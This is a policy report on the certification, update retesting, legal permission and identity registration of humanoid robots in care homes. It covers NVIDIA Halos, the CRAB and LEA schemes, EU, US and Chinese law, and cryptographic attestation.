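NVIDIA's Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab offers inspection before certification. According to ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026), it is the first inspection programme for the safety of physical AI to be accredited by ANAB, the American accreditation body. The lab began with self-driving vehicles, and ANAB widened its scope to include robotics standards in June 2025 (ANAB, 2025).

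According to NVIDIA, the laboratory gives the maker detailed checklists, holds a series of audits that each end with a list of open points, and issues a report. Its experts inspect product documents and check that the maker has correctly integrated parts of Halos, NVIDIA's own safety platform. All About Circuits explains that the maker can then take the resulting certificate to a certification body for final approval.

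Quartz (2026) reports that TÜV Rheinland, TÜV SÜD and UL Solutions have accepted the laboratory as part of their certification workflows. Agility plans to have the laboratory check Digit against standards including IEC 61508 and ISO 13849. This could save work on the computer and its safety software, but confirming that the computer is integrated correctly would not show that Digit can stop mid-step.

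### Certifying a robot for a task

Tord Eide and Einar Holt of Wybe Labs, a company that develops governance tools for autonomous systems, propose approving a robot for a particular task. Their ARC preprint sets out three layers:

1. **The model.** The exact version that the robot will use takes Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-Agentic test.
2. **The whole robot.** An independent body assesses eight abilities, such as planning, generalization and recognizing when not to act, under a scheme called CRAB.
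3. **The job.** A scheme called Levels of Earned Autonomy (LEA) grants permission to one identified robot for one class of task at one site.

LEA is the most useful layer for the care home because the permission can lapse. Eide and Holt would suspend the permission automatically after a minor injury or near miss, and revoke it after any harm to a vulnerable person. Experience in a warehouse would not count towards permission in a care home. Tasks that involve physically assisting someone would always need live supervision.

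The first layer is less demanding. Eide and Holt propose provisional approval for a model that breaks physical constraints in fewer than 15% of test scenarios, which allows violations in up to about one in seven. Their meal-delivery robot example uses illustrative scores, and they report no robot test of their own.

*CRAB-H* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a draft for peer review, adds a profile for each healthcare task. The profile defines the task, the abilities it needs, which of them are critical, the evidence required and the conditions of use. A robot must pass every critical requirement it is certified on, so excellent navigation cannot compensate for poor fall detection. For safety, this rule is better than averaging the scores.

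The worked example is helping a patient move between a bed and a wheelchair. The last column below shows how high the failure rate could still be, at 95% confidence, if every one of the minimum number of trials succeeds.

| Critical requirement | Minimum evidence | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupt the transfer if unexpected force exceeds 50 N | 20 transfers | 14% |
| Detect an imbalance above 8° and begin support within 150 ms | 15 simulated events | 18% |
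| Pause within 500 ms of a sign of distress | 30 scenarios | 10% |
| Position the patient within 50 mm and 5° | 20 transfers | 14% |
| Obtain consent before starting and at each phase | 25 interactions | 11% |

Eide and Holt acknowledge that small trials leave high failure rates possible, and they call for monitoring after deployment. Still, a robot that misses one fall in ten has about a 21% chance of detecting all 15 simulated events. The minimum number of events should be much higher for a task in which a resident could break a hip.

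If evaluators cannot score a requirement consistently, the scheme moves it out of certification and into LEA, where human supervision has to cover it. That is sensible for a sixth requirement, preserving the patient's dignity, but the same rule could remove fall detection from the certificate if evaluators disagreed about what counts as a fall. A safety-critical requirement that nobody can score reliably should block certification instead.

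*CRAB-H* does not evaluate any robots. Eide and Holt first present the evaluators' agreement score of 0.58 as hypothetical but later describe the scores as results from a pilot study, so it is unclear whether anyone measured it. They have not published the accident records from which they derived the eight abilities. They declare their company's commercial interest and say the scheme does not replace legal approval. For now, a care home could use the task profile and the pass rule, but should not treat either scheme as an established certification.

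### Retesting after an update

As a practical test, an update voids a piece of evidence if the new software could have produced a different result. The maker can list every part that changed, reassess the claims that depend on those parts, and choose tests accordingly.

| Change | Claims to reopen | Proportionate retest |
|---|---|---|
| Translated screen text | Usually none | Confirm that nothing else changed and the text is correct |
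| The home's map or task rules | Where the robot may go, and how fast | Test every changed route and rule |
| Planner or VLA | Harmful actions, contact and balance | Repeat the task, refusal and stress tests, with a sample of physical stops |
| Balance controller | Stops, falls and contact | Repeat stops at every phase of the step, and push and trip tests |
| Safety sensor or safety controller | Detection and the order to stop | Recalculate PFHD, test again and return to the certifier |
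| A new task, such as delivering medicine | The top claim | Prepare a new safety case |

The VLA row includes balance because a retrained model may swing the arms differently. If the maker keeps the safety controller separate from the model, a cryptographic fingerprint of the controller's software can show that the update left it unchanged. The evidence for the controller's logic then remains valid, and only its interaction with the new model needs testing. EmbodiedGovBench's upgrade scenarios could supply some of the simulated tests.

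A staged release limits the harm from faults that the tests miss. If an update caused an average of one injury every 5,000 operating hours, releasing it to 1,000 robots that each work 16 hours a day would cause about three injuries on the first day. Releasing it to only ten of those robots first would carry about a 20% chance of any injury in the first week.

The low exposure also makes the first stage a weak test. In this example, there is an 80% chance that the week would pass without an injury, and the maker might wrongly conclude that the update was safe. The maker should therefore compare the new version's near misses with the old version's before each expansion. Since the first robots updated expose residents to a less familiar version, a home should agree in advance to take part, and could begin with routes used only by staff.

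Rollback means returning a robot to an earlier software version. The robot should do this while seated or docked, since restarting the balance controller in a corridor could make it fall. Rollback can also conflict with security, because a robot should refuse old software with known flaws. The maker could package the old learned model with the latest security fixes, test that combination before the release, and sign it as a new version. If the robot's planner runs in the cloud, the household also needs a contract that keeps the previous planner available.

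### Agreeing changes in advance

Reviewing every update from scratch could delay useful fixes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers medical device manufacturers an alternative called a predetermined change control plan. The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the agreed methods. The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale.

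LEA instead limits a robot's autonomy according to how it learns. A robot whose model is frozen, or changes only through tested releases, can reach the second-highest of the six autonomy levels. One that learns on site has a lower limit, and one that learns from the whole fleet normally has to work under supervision. Eide and Holt concede that the monitoring needed to enforce these limits must be specified further. A follow-up paper in preparation, *ARC-2*, is meant to measure how far a robot's behaviour has moved from its certified baseline.

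The FDA's approach is a better starting point for updates because it requires the maker to specify the changes and tests before seeing the results. LEA adds a way to suspend permission if the robot performs badly after an update, which the care home also needs.

For the care-home robot, a plan might let the maker retrain the VLA to grip a new tray, provided the safety and balance controllers stay unchanged. The robot would have to pass the earlier refusal tests again and complete 300 deliveries without a dangerous spill, which would show with 95% confidence that such spills occur in fewer than about 1% of deliveries. If the new tray were heavier, the maker would also have to repeat the stopping trials. A plan to let the VLA "learn new household tasks" would be too vague to approve.

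Medical AI is often easier to retest than a robot. A program that finds tumours can analyse the same scans before and after an update. But a robot's actions change what it sees next, so replaying old camera recordings cannot show how a new model would complete a delivery. The agreed tests for robots would have to include simulation and physical runs.

### Certifiers paid by makers

Makers usually choose and pay their certifiers, which gives the certifier a reason to keep the customer happy. Many certifiers also sell advice. TÜV Rheinland helps robot makers with risk assessments and also validates their safety functions. UL Solutions (2026) sells both certification and consultancy, and says it has processes to manage conflicts of interest. It does not offer consultancy to customers it officially assesses under EU medical device rules. A similar separation would make sense for care-home robots.

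NVIDIA has a different conflict, because its laboratory inspects how well other companies have integrated NVIDIA's products. A successful inspection helps NVIDIA sell those products. Its engineers may be slow to recognize a flaw in their own platform, although they know it better than most outsiders. The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 allows some inspection bodies, with safeguards, to be part of companies that supply the items being inspected, so accreditation alone does not show that a laboratory is an independent third party. A buyer would need to ask which type of independence ANAB assessed.

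ANAB's executive director, Doug Leonard, argues that AI safety evaluations are credible only if the evaluators can demonstrate competence and impartiality, which accreditation checks. This reasonably answers the objection that any company could set up a laboratory and sell certificates. But an accreditor mainly reviews a certifier's procedures and samples its work, so it may miss a poor decision about one robot. Accreditation also cannot make up for the lack of an accepted test for a falling humanoid.

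Liability gives certifiers another reason to be careful, but it can take many years to have an effect. TÜV Rheinland certified the quality system of PIP, a French maker of breast implants that secretly used industrial silicone. The scandal became public in 2010. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that such certifiers had no general duty to inspect devices, and a Paris appeal court did not find TÜV Rheinland negligent until 2021. In the 11 years between the scandal and that finding, a robot maker could replace its model dozens of times.

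Changing who pays certifiers could help sooner. A group of care homes or their insurers could hire a reviewer to examine the claims that lack accepted evidence, and publish the scope and exclusions of each certificate. The reviewer would depend on these clients for future work, and makers could not shop around for the most lenient assessment.

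## Getting legal permission to sell and operate

Whether a maker may sell a robot, or a care home may run one, depends on product law, the rules for the place where the robot works and, increasingly, trade controls. A certificate alone does not give permission to do either. The EU, the United States and China do not appear to require government approval of humanoids as a class before they work among people. Most obligations come from laws written for machines, consumer goods or radio equipment.

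### The EU's Machinery Regulation

From 20 January 2027, the main law for robots sold in the EU will be *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive that made a driver or operator responsible for a machine's movement, according to an impact assessment published by the Austrian Parliament. The cut-off applies to each individual robot, so one designed in 2026 but built in February 2027 must meet the new rules.

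The maker of the care-home robot would have to take five steps:

1. Define the robot's limits, including its intended use and any misuse that people could reasonably foresee.
2. Identify the hazards and reduce the risks, first through design, then through protective measures, and only then through warnings.
3. Show that the robot meets the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III of the Regulation.
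4. Follow the conformity assessment procedure for that category of machine.
5. Sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark.

The first step is awkward for a general-purpose robot, because the Regulation defines machinery as parts joined for "a specific application". A maker can name several applications, such as carrying linen and serving meals, but "general assistance" would be too vague for anyone to assess the risks. The maker might instead sell the robot as partly completed machinery, which cannot yet perform a specific application. Whoever completed it would then take on the manufacturer's duties, so a care home should make sure that someone else completes it.

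Robots for private homes may fall outside the Regulation, because it excludes household appliances intended for domestic use if they come under EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment. It is an open question whether a humanoid that folds towels is a household appliance, and a maker's answer would determine which safety requirements the robot has to meet.

A member state may not block the sale of a robot that complies, but it may set its own rules to protect people while the robot is in use. So the care home must also follow national workplace safety law and the conditions of its own licence.

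### When an outsider has to check the robot

Annex I of the Regulation lists the machines that need special assessment procedures. Humanoids are not on the list, so their makers can normally assess them without involving an outside body.

The main exception is for systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure a safety function. For these, the maker must involve a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state. The notified body has to assess only the machine learning system, so its involvement would not show that an independent assessor had examined the rest of the robot.

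| Design of the care-home robot | Must a notified body assess it? |
|---|---|
| A VLA chooses the movements, and a conventional scanner and logic order the stop | Not because of the VLA |
| A learned person detector orders the stop | Yes, if the detector counts as self-evolving |
| A learned balance controller carries out the stop | Arguably, on the same condition |

The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term could cover only systems that keep learning after sale, which would exclude a person detector that the maker froze before sale, or it could cover any system that acquired its behaviour through training. The broader reading fits the Regulation's purpose better, since a frozen detector can also fail to recognize a resident under a blanket. Until authorities settle the question, a maker should ask a notified body before assuming it doesn't need one.

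The last row shows the legal side of the fail-passive gap. The Regulation defines a safety function as one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase the risk. On a walking robot, the protective stop fails if the balance controller fails, so it is hard to argue that the controller has no part in the safety function, even if the maker sells it as ordinary walking software.

For autonomous mobile machinery, the Regulation adds the role of supervisor. According to CEMA, the European association of farm machinery makers, the machine must send information and alerts to this person, who can stop and restart it remotely. In the care home, someone on the night shift would need the time and training to respond. A remote stop would still rely on the balance controller to keep the robot upright.

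The Regulation treats a change after sale as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, and it both makes the machine more dangerous and requires certain new protective measures. A manufacturer's planned retraining of a VLA would therefore usually not count, even if it greatly changed the robot's behaviour. The original risk assessment must cover foreseeable changes in self-evolving behaviour, but a buyer should still ask for the retests described earlier.

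### Selling a walking robot without a harmonised standard

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the European Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. If a maker follows one, authorities presume the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. No harmonised standard fully covers a walking humanoid, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), which summarizes a guide for buyers.

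Walking robots are still legal despite this gap, but the maker has to show, requirement by requirement, that its own solution is good enough, and cannot point to a standard if an authority disagrees. The safety case described in the previous section would be a sensible way to organize that evidence.

Several requirements in Annex III are difficult for a biped:

- **Stability.** The robot must be stable enough to avoid falling during any action.
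- **Loss of power.** An interruption must not lead to a hazardous situation.
- **Held objects.** Nothing the robot holds may fall, which includes a tray of soup.
- **Limits on behaviour.** A self-evolving robot designed to work with some autonomy must not act outside its defined task and movement space.

A maker may fall short of an objective that the state of the art cannot meet, provided it comes as close as possible. This could help the maker of a walking robot, but an authority might reply that a wheeled base already meets the objective. The maker would have to explain why the task needs legs.

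The Regulation is more flexible about emergency stops than the electrical equipment standard, EN 60204-1, which requires them to end with the power off. The Regulation requires an emergency stop to end the hazardous process as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and lets it trigger protective movements. A robot that sits down before its power goes off fits this wording well. A separate rule for normal stops requires the power to be cut once the machine has stopped, unless the machine needs power for operational reasons and the stop is monitored.

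The maker of a walking humanoid may assess its own robot, even though no harmonised standards cover all the relevant requirements, because humanoids are not on the list. Hand-fed circular saws are on the list, so a saw maker that does not follow such standards must go to a notified body.

### AI and cybersecurity law in the EU

Until July 2026, AI safety systems in machinery were due to come under two sets of technical requirements, one in the Machinery Regulation and one in the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this when it took effect on 27 July. It moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, so most of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery.

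The Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules, such as those on risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy and monitoring after sale. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, a maker can use those developed for the AI Act. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, describes the change as a reorganization of duties but cautions that its effect depends on what the Commission writes.

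From January 2027, a notified body will have to assess any learned safety function on the list, but it may have no detailed AI requirements to apply until August 2028, about 18 months later. Until then, it would have to judge a learned person detector against general duties, such as preventing errors in the control logic from creating hazards.

The new requirements may not apply to the VLA. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act treats AI in a product as high-risk only if two conditions hold: the AI is a safety component or is itself the product, and the law requires a third party to assess that product. The Omnibus widened neither condition for ordinary robot control. Under its recitals, AI used only for automation or convenience does not perform a safety function. The definition of a safety component also covers parts whose failure endangers people, which could include a VLA that steers a 60 kg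 robot. But the second condition is still not met if the maker is allowed to assess its own robot.

This means the care home's robot may carry a CE mark even though no independent body has examined the model that decides what to do with a cup of tablets.

The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for connected products, covers more of the robot's software. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours. This duty also covers products already on the market. The main requirements, such as secure design and security updates, apply from 11 December 2027. Makers must generally provide security support for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter.

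### Who has authority in the United States

American law divides robots by who might get hurt and what the robot is for.

| Authority | What it can do about the care-home robot | Approval before use? |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace safety regulator (OSHA) or its state equivalent | Act against an employer that exposes staff to recognized hazards | No general approval of robots |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) | Seek recalls of dangerous consumer products | No |
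| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Regulate a robot intended for medical use | Sometimes |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Authorize radio and other communications equipment | Yes, but not for physical safety |
| States | License the home and regulate public pavements | Depends on the state |

OSHA has no standard specific to robots. It relies mainly on each employer's general duty to protect staff, and on rules for particular hazards and equipment. That duty does not cover care home residents or visitors, because they are not employees. A maker of consumer products must tell the CPSC about a serious safety defect, normally within 24 hours of learning of it. But a robot built for care homes and sold only to businesses may not count as a consumer product. If it only carries linen and meals, it is unlikely to be a medical device either.

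The care-home robot could therefore reach residents without any federal agency checking how it falls. The risk of lawsuits and the home's state licence would still give the maker and the operator reasons to be careful, but those incentives are weaker than a prior check while nobody knows how often such a robot falls.

The most important federal permission for a new humanoid now comes from the FCC and depends on where the robot was made. The definition behind the July restrictions, set out in Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List*, covers mobile ground robots over 4.4 pounds (2 kg) that operate at a distance from a person and have an environmental sensor, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software for functions such as navigation or remote control. Virtually any humanoid would qualify. Because the definition doesn't depend on shape, it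 also includes robot vacuums and lawn mowers, as National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* notes.

"Foreign-produced" includes many robots assembled by American companies. To count as domestic, a robot must be manufactured in the United States, and domestic parts must make up more than 65% of the cost of its components. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. A humanoid built in Ohio with 60% domestic parts by cost would therefore be foreign-produced. Makers can ask for conditional approval through the Department of War until 1 January 2028, according to The Hacker News' *FCC Blocks New Foreign-Produced Robots and Power Inverters Over Cyber Risks* (2026).

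Digital Trends' *The US is trying to kick foreign robots out* reports that founders of robotics companies say the 65% threshold is nearly impossible to meet today because American motors and sensors are expensive, slow to arrive or unavailable. Agility Robotics and Nori Robotics welcome the rule as protection from cheaper Chinese competitors. Robots imported only for research are exempt for now.

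The definition excludes medical devices, including powered walking aids. A foreign maker could in principle avoid the restriction by designing its humanoid as a medical device, but it would then have to meet the FDA's requirements for the medical use it claimed.

The House has passed a ban on military use of Chinese robots, and a Senate plan would limit federal use of them. Both measures also concern a robot's origin, and neither would require a maker to show that its humanoid can work safely near the public.

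### Binding rules and export licences in China

In China, a national standard labelled GB is mandatory, while one labelled GB/T is recommended and binds a maker only if a law or contract requires it or the maker claims to comply with it. Most of the country's large humanoid programme consists of plans and recommended standards. 24 Chasa reports that the industry ministry has proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids, partly to fill a gap in binding standards for the sector. That standard is still a draft and is separate from China's rule on identity codes for robots.

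The newest binding rule is about exports. On 30 November 2026, the commerce ministry and the customs administration announced that certain legged robots will need an export licence from 29 December. Global Times' *China to impose export controls on certain legged robots* gives the criteria:

| Criterion | Robots on legs | Robots on legs with wheels |
|---|---|---|
| Weight under rated load, with batteries | 80 kg or more | 80 kg or more |
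| Weight under rated load, without batteries | 65 kg or more | 65 kg or more |
| Stable operation in extreme temperatures | 55 °C or above, or −30 °C or below | Same |
| Communication | Radio or satellite | Same |
| Top speed | 20 km/h or more | 25 km/h or more |
| Range | 15 km or more | 25 km or more |
| Jump | 60 cm or more | 100 cm or more |
| Obstacle height | 30 cm or more | 80 cm or more |

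Lightning, the half-marathon robot, averaged about 25 km/h, which exceeds the speed threshold. The care-home robot is harder to classify. It walks slowly and weighs 60 kg, but a rated load of 20 kg of linen would bring it to 80 kg.

Global Times reports that a robot is controlled if it meets any one criterion. Read literally, that would include every legged robot with Wi-Fi. Yet The Straits Times' *China curbs humanoid robot exports over security concerns* describes the controls as covering some of the most advanced humanoids, and the manufacturer UBTech told reporters that the controls would not directly affect its business. Global Times also mentions an exclusion for two-legged robots that cannot be assembled into a controlled system, but does not explain how it works. A foreign buyer would be safer getting written confirmation of a robot's status before paying a deposit.

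The controls also cover strong, compact joints and several kinds of software designed for legged robots, including operating systems and tools for training models. If sending a software update to a Chinese robot already in someone's home counts as an export, a security fix might have to wait for a licence.

The ministry says it is concerned about military use, such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal, so a licence would give the care home no evidence about safety.

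### Permits for robots on pavements

Governments have more experience with delivery robots, which already share pavements with children and older people. South Korea changed its laws in 2023 to let outdoor mobile robots use pavements as pedestrians do, once they pass a safety certification. The original certification scheme had 16 tests, including ones for staying within the operating area and using pedestrian crossings. Since April 2023, Japan's traffic rules have instead required the operator of a small remotely operated vehicle to notify the prefecture's public safety commission at least a week before starting.

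Many American states have written their own laws. The table gives the conditions in Washington's 2019 law and Pennsylvania's 2020 law, as first adopted, to show how far state laws differ.

| Place | Weight or size | Top speed on pavements | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Up to 500 kg | 15 km/h | Certification and insurance |
| Japan | 120 cm long, 70 cm wide, 120 cm high | 6 km/h | Emergency stop and a displayed notification number |
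| Washington | Under 120 lb (54 kg) without cargo | 6 mph (10 km/h) | Device number, operator's contact details, $100,000 of liability cover |
| Pennsylvania | Up to 550 lb (250 kg) without cargo | 12 mph (19 km/h) | Device number, owner's contact details, $100,000 of liability cover |

A 1.6 m tall, 60 kg humanoid would exceed Washington's weight limit and Japan's height limit. It would meet the weight limits in South Korea and Pennsylvania, but legislators designed these rules around robots on wheels.

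The limits on weight and speed are a poor guide to the harm a biped could do. A 60 kg robot moving at 6 km/h has about 83 J of kinetic energy, but it could release 410 J in a fall. The emergency stop that Japan requires could cause that fall.

Other conditions transfer well. A visible number and contact details let a visitor report a robot that has bumped into someone. Compulsory insurance gives an injured person someone to claim from, although $100,000 would cover little of the cost of a serious hip or head injury. Notification lets an authority know where robots are operating, at little cost to the operator. South Korea's certification is the best model for humanoids because it tests the robot's behaviour in the setting where people will meet it. A version for walking robots would also need to test how they respond to pushes, trips, mid-step stops and loss of power.

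None of these permits was written for robots inside care homes. The equivalent for a care home would be a condition in its licence, such as a requirement to notify the inspectorate before letting a balancing robot near residents.

### Adapting existing law or creating a new regulator

The broadest policy proposal for these robots is *Embodied AI* (2025), by Perlo and colleagues, which examines frameworks in the US, the UK and the EU. They classify the risks, which include people tricking a robot into violence, loss of privacy at home and the displacement of workers. They describe an "alarming policy vacuum" on the safety of embodied AI and propose measures including mandatory testing and certification, and clearer liability.

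In Europe in 2027, the Machinery Regulation imposes binding duties on stability, control errors and shared space, and its penalties may include criminal ones, so "vacuum" is too strong a word there. It is more accurate for the United States, at least for residents and visitors. Perlo and colleagues themselves caution that new policy that ignores existing frameworks could impede safety.

Le Fil Robotique reports that Agility Robotics' chief executive, Peggy Johnson, wants the United States to favour voluntary, industry-led standards over binding rules. Voluntary standards can adapt faster than legislation, and Agility has practical experience that regulators lack. But the company would help write the standards for its own products, and a maker in financial trouble could ignore them.

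One argument for adapting product law instead of creating a separate licence for humanoids is that humanoids are hard to define. A humanoid licence could miss a four-legged robot that might fall down stairs, yet burden a wheeled machine that is unlikely to fall. Existing authorities can order withdrawals and recalls, and they understand batteries, brakes and electrical faults, which a new agency would have to learn about. A separate regime could also recreate the regulatory overlap that the EU has just removed for AI in machinery.

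Supporters of a dedicated regulator can argue that the existing ones leave gaps. In the American care home, one agency protects the staff, another may or may not cover the product, and nobody examines the robot before it is used around residents. A single regulator could collect reports of falls and near misses from every setting, and notice that a faulty update is causing similar accidents in warehouses and homes. It could also suspend one version of a model across a whole fleet. Its licences could specify the robot, task and site, in line with Eide and Holt's proposal for permission.

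A licence needs a test, however, and there is no accepted test for how a walking robot stops or for what happens when it falls on a person. A regulator that had to issue licences next year would either refuse nearly every biped or approve them on evidence it could not properly judge. Approving them on such evidence may be worse than having no licence, since care homes would reasonably take the approval as proof of safety.

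The EU could take a better first step under its existing Machinery Regulation. The Commission must put a category of machine on the strictest list if the category presents a serious inherent risk and meets any one of four further conditions. Two of these conditions are a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology, and balancing robots that work near the public appear to meet both. If a member state raises a concern about a category, the Commission must assess it immediately. The main obstacle is evidence of serious risk, because the assessment draws on at least four years of accident data and few humanoids have worked among people for that long.

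Listing these robots would require a notified body to assess the whole machine, including its legs. It would face the same shortage of tests, but it could at least refuse a weak argument before the robot was sold. The category should depend on active balance and public access, so that it covers a robot dog in a hospital but not a wheeled humanoid in a fenced factory.

The United States has no comparable list to extend, so the argument for a new body is stronger there. Congress could begin by making one agency responsible for robots used around the public, with the power to collect incident reports and order recalls. It could require a licence once there are accepted tests of how robots stop and fall.

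## Identifying and registering each robot

A recall works only if owners can tell an affected robot from thousands that look the same. A licence for one robot at one site works only if an inspector can check that the right robot is there. Suppose a visitor to the care home finds a humanoid standing beside her father's bed at night. She or the staff might want an identity system to answer four questions:

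- **Which machine is this?** It could be the home's own robot or an identical one that a contractor brought in yesterday.
- **Who is responsible for it?** That might be the maker, the owner, the home or a maintenance company.
- **What software is it running?** The certifier may have tested a different version.
- **Who is controlling it now?** It could be the learned model, a member of staff or a remote operator.

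The answers change at very different rates. A robot may keep its body for years and change owners once or twice, but it can get new software every few months and switch to remote operation within seconds. A number stamped on its back can show which machine it is and who made it. To show who owns it, what software it runs and whether it is being operated remotely, somebody has to keep a record up to date, or the robot has to transmit this information itself.

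### China's 29-character code

China has the most developed identity system for humanoids. In February 2026 the humanoid standards committee under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) released an initiative for cooperation on robot identity, according to the Chinese news site Huanqiu. On 22 May the committee launched a platform for managing humanoids from production to recycling, together with a standard on the same subject.

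Each robot gets a 29-character code. Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026) gives its four segments:

| Segment | Characters | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 2 | The robot's country |
| Enterprise | 4 | The maker |
| Product model | 6 | The type of robot |
| Serial number | 17 | The individual machine |

Xinhua calls the code's characters digits, but ECNS's *Humanoid robots to get life-cycle tracing ID numbers* (2026) reports a mix of numerals and letters. According to The Next Web, the code also captures the robot's hardware, AI capability and training history. The four segments have room only for the country, maker, model and serial number, so any such details must be in the platform's records, which the code is used to look up. Someone who has the code but no access to the platform can't see them.

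The standard applies to makers, service companies, sellers, users and recyclers, as VietTimes' *Trung Quốc thiết lập “căn cước số” cho robot hình người* explains. Xinhua's English report and a Chinese report by the same agency describe duties at each stage of a robot's life:

1. **Production.** The maker controls quality throughout the process and gives the robot a permanent code.
2. **Sale and use.** Every humanoid sold or used in China has to be on file in a product information system.
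3. **Repair.** A service company that replaces a key part needs authorization, then has to re-bind the code to the robot and test the robot again.
4. **Defects.** The maker has to recall products that share a defect.
5. **End of life.** Before recycling, someone has to wipe the robot's stored data and remove all its bindings. Nobody may refurbish and resell a scrapped robot.

The repair rule could be especially useful to the care home. A new ankle motor might change how the robot stops, in which case the old stopping trials would no longer apply. The rule would help here only if the motor counted as a key part and the new test measured stopping, not just whether the motor turns. Neither report specifies which parts count as key or what the new test includes.

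The platform reportedly also holds live data. Liu Chuanhou, chief operating officer of the Hubei Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, told ECNS that it gives access at any time to a robot's joint wear, battery status, operational accuracy, maintenance records and the settings in which it has worked. He expects this to help locate faults and determine liability, and to let second-hand buyers verify a robot without repeated testing.

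The last of these benefits is doubtful. Joint data can show that a used robot is worn, but not whether a robot that spent its first two years in a factory can work safely around frail residents. Xinhua's summaries of the standard also don't list live reporting among the duties, so it may be a platform feature that not every maker has to supply.

At launch, more than 28,000 robots of over 200 models had codes. Xinhua repeated the figure on 9 June, and no newer count appears to be public. VietTimes reports that Chinese makers had released more than 330 models by 2025, so many models probably had no codes yet. Output is expected to pass 100,000 humanoids in 2026, so the register has to grow several-fold to keep up.

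The 28,000 figure may also overstate how widely the new system was being used. Eight days before the launch, ECNS reported that official numbering had not begun. Large makers already had their own numbering systems, and VietTimes reports that the standard had to be compatible with them. Many of the first codes may therefore have been converted from existing records. Unitree says all its machines are now connected to the platform.

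### Is the code compulsory?

Xinhua's English report describes a strict rule of "no code, no market access", but neither of the agency's reports gives the standard's number or names a law that makes it binding.

Other accounts from the time describe the duty as still to come. ECNS reported that official numbering would start only after national standards were released. Global Times' *‘ID cards’ for humanoid robots to strengthen domestic industry* (2026) says that every humanoid must have an unalterable code "in the future". In June, Beijing Municipal Government's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) still described the dedicated "ID cards" as a future step.

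The committee's powers also suggest that the system is not legally required. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardization, describes the committee's main job as writing sector standards, and under China's Standardization Law normally only national standards can be mandatory. More than 30 leading makers and a group of cities including Beijing and Wuhan signed agreements to promote the system, which suggests that it relies more on persuasion than compulsion.

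MIIT began work on binding rules only in December. Its *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026) invites comments by 9 December on plans to draft nine mandatory national standards for humanoids. Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that one of them, an ethics standard, would require a unique, tamper-proof identifier. ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) reports an 18-month drafting period and lists rules on systems for the "registro" of robots, Spanish for either registering them or recording data.

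The code itself was therefore probably not a legal requirement in early December 2026, although buyers or local authorities could insist on it. A maker planning to sell humanoids in China should ask the ministry, and can expect a binding rule by about 2028 if the drafting stays on schedule.

Even a compulsory code would leave much of the visitor's problem unsolved:

| Question | What the code and platform provide |
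|---|---|
| Which machine is this? | An answer, provided the number is genuine |
| Who is responsible for it? | The maker's identity, and perhaps other parties in the filing |
| What software is it running? | Reportedly a training history, but no known check of the current version |
| Who is controlling it now? | Nothing in the published descriptions |

### Proving identity with a key

Requiring the code to be "unalterable" does not prevent tampering, because anyone can copy a printed number, and anyone who takes over the robot's computer can change a stored one. The ban on reselling scrapped robots gives dishonest dealers a motive to swap numbers, since a worn-out robot is worth more with the number of a well-maintained one.

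A cryptographic key is much harder to copy if it never leaves a secure chip. Suppose the care home's medicine room has an electronic door that should open only for an approved robot. The check would work like this:

1. **Key.** At the factory, the robot's chip generates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key.
2. **Certificate.** The maker signs a statement that this public key belongs to the robot with this identity code.
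3. **Challenge.** When the robot reaches the door, the door sends it a random number that it has never used before.
4. **Response.** The chip signs the number with its private key, and the door checks the signature with the public key. Recording the reply is no use to a thief, because the next number will be different.
5. **Attestation.** The chip also signs a fingerprint of the robot's software, and the door compares it with the fingerprints of approved versions.
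6. **Revocation.** The door checks that nobody has withdrawn approval for the key or the software version.

The software fingerprint builds up along the same chain of programs as in secure boot. Before each program runs, the chip updates a stored value R:

R(new) = H(R(old) ‖ H(program))

H is a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short, practically unique value, and ‖ joins two values end to end. Changing one character in the walking controller changes the final R, and so does loading the same programs in a different order. The maker has to include the VLA's file in this process, or the door could approve a robot with an untested model.

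Together these steps answer the first question well and the third in part. They leave several gaps:

- **Relays.** An impostor at the door could forward the challenge to the genuine robot elsewhere and return its reply. The door could limit the time allowed for a reply, or ask the robot to flash a pattern that a camera can see.
- **Moved chips.** The key identifies the chip, so a thief could put the robot's main board into another body. The record should also list the legs and other key parts, ideally with a key of their own.
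- **Later intrusion.** The fingerprint describes the software at startup. An intruder who exploited a flaw an hour later could leave it unchanged.
- **Cloud planners.** The robot cannot measure a model that runs on somebody else's server, so the cloud service would have to attest to its own version.

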